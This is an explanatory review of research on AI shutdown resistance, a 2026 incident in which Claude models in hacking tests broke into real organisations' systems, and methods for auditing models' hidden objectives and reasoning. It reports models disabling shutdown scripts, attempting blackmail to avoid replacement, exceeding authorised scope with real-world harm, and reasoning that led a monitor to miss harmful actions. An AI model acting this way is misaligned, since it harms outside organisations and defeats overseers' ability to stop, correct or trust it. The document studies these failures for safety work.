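*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended the work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown. The rates differed greatly between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models interfered in up to 97% of trials (95% interval: 96–98%).

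Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less obedient when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user prompt, which holds a user's requests. The result was consistent across models, and nobody has established why. OpenAI trains its models to put the developer first, so moving the instruction to the system prompt should have made them more obedient.

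### Giving the shutdown priority

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. The model had to solve all the problems and allow a shutdown that would keep it from finishing them, and nobody had told it which mattered more. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
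| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. The 7% looks worse than Palisade's results partly because DeepMind used a stricter measure. In the first four versions, DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was to fetch the next problem. Looking at a file or trying to submit early counted as a failure, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

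BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication that used Palisade's code and measure. With the original instructions, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in another 100. Zero resistance in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

Ambiguity explains Gemini's behaviour well, but it doesn't explain all of Palisade's results. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs, although Palisade told it to allow one "even if you have not completed the task". Some models still often disabled the shutdown script when Palisade told them that this instruction took priority over all others.

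DeepMind's researchers tested Palisade's clearer prompts in their own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompt. DeepMind's prompt gave the shutdown priority and also told the model to keep fetching problems. The second instruction was included because Gemini sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to comply. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from that instruction. Testing each change separately would show how much.

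### Does protecting a task count as protecting oneself?

The resistance has at least three possible explanations, and they predict different results. The model may be protecting its task, protecting itself, or treating the shutdown as part of a puzzle. DeepMind's researchers found signs of the third in Gemini's written reasoning. When Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown was part of the real challenge in 33% of runs without an advance instruction and 89% of runs with one.

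| Explanation | Shutdown after the task | Clear priority for the shutdown | Warning that the model itself will be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the task | No resistance | Little or none | No change |
| Protecting itself | Resistance continues | Some may remain | More resistance |
| Solving a supposed puzzle | Hard to predict | Little or none | Hard to predict |
| What researchers found | No resistance | None in DeepMind's tests, some in Palisade's | More in Palisade's tests, no change in DeepMind's |

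The first column of results is the best evidence for task protection, because a model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before. The last column is less clear. Palisade's researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", and resistance rose substantially in every model they tested. The increase could reflect self-preservation, or the models may have been playing a part suggested by the warning, which sounds like a line from a film. Testing an equally dramatic warning about another program's only copy would help distinguish these explanations.

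Members of the DeepMind team distinguish narrow self-preservation, where a model avoids shutdown only because it would be unable to finish its current task, from general self-preservation, where training has given it a tendency to keep itself running whatever the task. They think the maths test provides almost no evidence of the general kind.

Critics reply that theorists have long warned about this narrow kind of self-preservation. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence, so a model could work out in each new task that it should avoid shutdown, without any lasting wish to survive. On this view, a clear instruction fixes only one foreseen case, and designers can't list every harmful shortcut in advance.

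The two sides disagree mainly about how far plain instructions can control a model's goals. If models obey an instruction like "never obstruct a shutdown", narrow self-preservation is a manageable fault. DeepMind's results support the view that such instructions work for one action in one environment, but the 97% figure counts against it for at least one model.

The resistance counts as a genuine strategy under the definition used for other trained agents, since it disappears when it no longer helps to finish the task. It is also partly a specification flaw wherever the prompt did not specify the priority. The maths test doesn't show that any model values survival for its own sake. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025) are harder to explain as task protection, because most models placed in a fictional company still attempted blackmail to avoid replacement when they had no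 assigned goal and the replacement shared their aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario. All these models are now more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### A hacking test with a real internet connection

The shutdown experiments were deliberate, but in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to diagnose an accident to which the instructions, the set-up and the models had all contributed. Claude models were taking "capture-the-flag" tests, in which the player breaks into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of information. The models were supposed to be in a sealed simulation and were told in their prompts that they had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

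Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) named Irregular as the company that ran the tests with Anthropic, and reported that two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to model failures. The models had regularly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they believed it.

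Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, reported that some outside experts also thought organisations need stronger operational controls over such systems. Other critics thought Anthropic had been too quick to accept the models' account. They argued that a model trained to complete tasks may settle on whatever belief lets it continue, and that reading its reasoning can't show what it believed. They proposed editing the transcripts to see whether a different belief would stop the attack, examining the models' internal activity, and running several models from the same point in a transcript.

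*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports experiments of all three kinds. In it, Anthropic withdrew its July judgement and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and described two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

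The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed and then entered a company's database. The researchers later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each response the model had received from the systems it contacted, without context. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. It had described the responses as part of the simulation in 72%, and hadn't addressed whether the systems were real in 27%.

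That gap exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each response looked real, and the copies hadn't first read a false statement that there was no internet access. It was reasonable for the model to start with some confidence that it was in a simulation. Suppose a model is 99% sure of this, and each new sign is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent signs, Bayes' rule gives a 71% probability that the internet is real, and after ten it gives 99.8%. In practice the signs are not fully independent, since one very good simulation could produce them all. But the Mythos 5 run lasted for more than 1,800 actions, so the false statement does little to excuse what happened late in the run.

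### Editing the transcript to find the cause

The most informative experiments changed one thing in a transcript and let the model continue from there. In one, the researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. These stated doubts had almost no effect on its actions, since it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. It abandoned the original route only after reading an unambiguous message that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

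The other models responded to different changes.

| Model | Change with little effect | Change with a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs of a real internet | An unambiguous statement that the system was real |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business: action against it went from 69% to 67% | A notice forbidding access: 23%, mostly just reading; a firm note from the operator: 0% |
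| Internal research model | – | Permission to abandon a broken task: it always did so within four turns of losing its target |

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It knew the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. This false belief, which the model hardly ever checked, caused the attack. The instructions were also at fault because none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

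The internal research model had lost its assigned target because the test automatically switched the machine off after 24 hours. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. The model tried to quit seven more times before its session ended. A task that can't be completed or abandoned puts pressure on a model to look elsewhere, and the test's designers were responsible for that pressure.

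A reminder about scope became less effective as Mythos 5 kept working. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% after one turn of its own activity, and in 40% after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic's researchers call this momentum. It might also help explain why Palisade's models didn't follow an instruction in the system prompt, which comes before everything else, but nobody has tested that.

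Anthropic also ran other Claude models from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 declined the next step in about 23% of replays, the lowest rate of the nine models. Four others declined in about 80% or more, two of them every time. The instructions and setup were identical, so the difference came from the models. But the ranking depended on the transcript. Opus 5 always declined when continuing this transcript but almost never when continuing the internal research model's transcript, so a single incident is a poor way to compare two models.

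In new simulated tests of the same kind, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 31% for Opus 5. Whenever Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5 did so, it had written that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. The experiment therefore can't show how often those two models would do the same on the real internet.

Anthropic also looked for a cause in training but found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 2–3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, but the rate didn't grow during training, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging it. The researchers had also removed some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. When they trained another version from the same midpoint with more of these exercises, it averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale for biased reasoning,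 compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, so removing the exercises probably contributed.

The open connection was a bug in the configuration, the missing scope and broken exits were flaws in the specification, and the recklessness came from the models. An isolated network would have prevented all four incidents, and so would a model that stopped when it saw signs of real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which the internet access was deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 that access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it has given METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

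### How far can investigators trust a model's written reasoning?

Researchers can measure how often a model's stated reasoning leaves out a known cause of its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and selected the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a possible cause, that is only weak evidence that the cause had no effect.

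Questioning the model afterwards can also be misleading, because its answers can change with how it is questioned. Anthropic's researchers interrupted copies of the Mythos 5 transcript to ask whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, rising to 27% when they said that the answer was a private note. When it acknowledged some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. It then denied any risk in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% when asked to justify continuing, although it had received no new evidence.

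The researchers then used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. This may mean that the model had doubts it didn't write down. But the tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, because the talk of a simulation led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Investigators should therefore judge the actions before reading the model's explanation.

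The model's reasoning is still useful for suggesting causes to test. DeepMind's researchers noticed confusion about priorities in Gemini's reasoning, then confirmed that it was the cause by changing the prompt. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was part of the exercise, and the experiments with notices supported this as the reason for the attack. In both cases, the intervention gave stronger evidence of the cause than the reasoning did.

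A model's written reasoning can affect what it does next. Near the end of its run, the internal research model recognised a real company and stopped. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement said the internet was simulated. However, a statement that researchers insert may work more like an order than like the model's own conclusion.

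A single transcript can also be misleading. The original run looked like evidence of good judgement, but most replays continued the attack. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have stopped within another 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the replays that continued would always have carried on, waiting longer would make little difference. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

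### The warning from ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers had reported anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" near a swan. Herbert Terrace, who had led a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied the recordings and found that many of Nim's signs copied what the teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI researchers also risk reading human motives into behaviour, relying on anecdotes, and working without a clear theory or proper controls. They want researchers to state hypotheses that a result could refute and to be careful with words such as "scheming".

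Palisade's first reports fit the warning fairly well, since a result of 79 in 100 can easily lead people to talk of a survival instinct. The later work includes many of the requested controls, such as moving the shutdown to the end of the task, a kind of comparison that the early ape studies lacked.

Researchers who worry about these behaviours can also reply that a model can do damage without humanlike motives. A disabled shutdown script is a problem whether the model was protecting itself, finishing its maths or playing a role. That is a good reason to study the behaviour, but the motive still matters for predicting where the behaviour will appear next and for choosing a fix. Clearer instructions should stop a model that is confused, but may do little if the model is willing to ignore them.

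People can also over-interpret a model's behaviour in its favour. In July, Anthropic judged from what Claude had written that it sincerely held a mistaken belief. This explanation was harmless, but it needed testing too, because it is as much a claim about Claude's mind as "it wanted to survive".

### Can investigators find a cause that somebody planted?

In real incidents nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to tell whether an investigation succeeded. Auditing games avoid this problem by hiding a known objective in a model. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of the system that scored its answers. They gave it invented documents describing 52 such biases, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit some of these, and then also exploited others it had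 never practised.

Four teams who didn't know the objective had up to three days to find it. Three succeeded, using the training data, tools for examining the model's internal activity, and cleverly chosen questions. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. This is encouraging, but the successful teams could search the documents that described the biases, and such documents may not exist when a fault is accidental.

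*AuditBench* (2026) makes the game repeatable with 56 models that hide 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattering the user or secretly opposing AI regulation, and don't admit to it when asked. An automated investigator examines them with different tools. Several tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the investigator much, and the most useful ones used another model to write many varied prompts. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained into the models, with those that learned it from documents being easier to diagnose than those that learned it from examples of the behaviour.

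*Pando* (2026) tests whether examining a model's internals adds anything to asking the model to explain its choices. Its 720 models follow hidden decision rules and give true explanations, false ones or none. When the explanations were true, asking worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, the better internal tools improved predictions by a few percentage points, but several popular ones gave no reliable benefit. Investigators usually can't tell in advance whether an explanation is true.

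Planted faults have one disadvantage in common. Somebody chose them, so each has a single, fairly tidy cause, unlike the hacking incidents.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) retested the causes that a language model proposed for real failures. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet but never saves the report. The proposed cause might be that it stops once it has done the calculation. ProbeAgent builds "sibling" tasks that still require a file, the suspected trigger, but change the rest, for instance by replacing the spreadsheet with a database. It then runs the same agent on them. If there are at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent. If the error never recurs, ProbeAgent classes it as specific to the original task.

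The system proposed 239 causes and retested 119 of them.

| Result of the retest | Number of causes |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two thirds of siblings | 20 |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| It never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, only 21% met the standard for a recurring fault of the agent. Testing siblings is therefore a useful check on plausible explanations based on one transcript. But the 48 errors that never recurred may include rare faults, because ProbeAgent usually gives an agent three attempts at each sibling. With three siblings, an error with a 5% chance of occurring in each attempt will be absent from all nine attempts 63% of the time. One recurrence is enough for a sibling to count, however, so an error that occurs in 30% of attempts has about a 73% chance of reaching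 the two-thirds standard with three siblings.

The project also shows how often the test itself is faulty. ProbeAgent first checks that a correct solution passes each new task and that doing nothing fails. Over 1,451 rounds of task building, this check rejected 349 candidate tasks, and a language-model reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed it. In 565 rounds, the reviewer found a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. A faulty task could make an agent that takes such a shortcut look dishonest, or one that fails look incompetent.

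Two people checked a sample of the failure descriptions, accepting 90% of them and rejecting 83% of similar but wrong alternatives. This is better evidence that the descriptions are accurate than that the causes are correct. The same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, built and reviewed the tasks, explained the failures and judged most of the results, so a misunderstanding could go uncorrected at every stage.

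A recurring error also doesn't show that the suspected trigger causes it, because every sibling contains that trigger. For example, an agent that fails to save files may also stop early in tasks that require no file. Huang and colleagues could test this by checking whether the error disappears in a second set of siblings built without the trigger.
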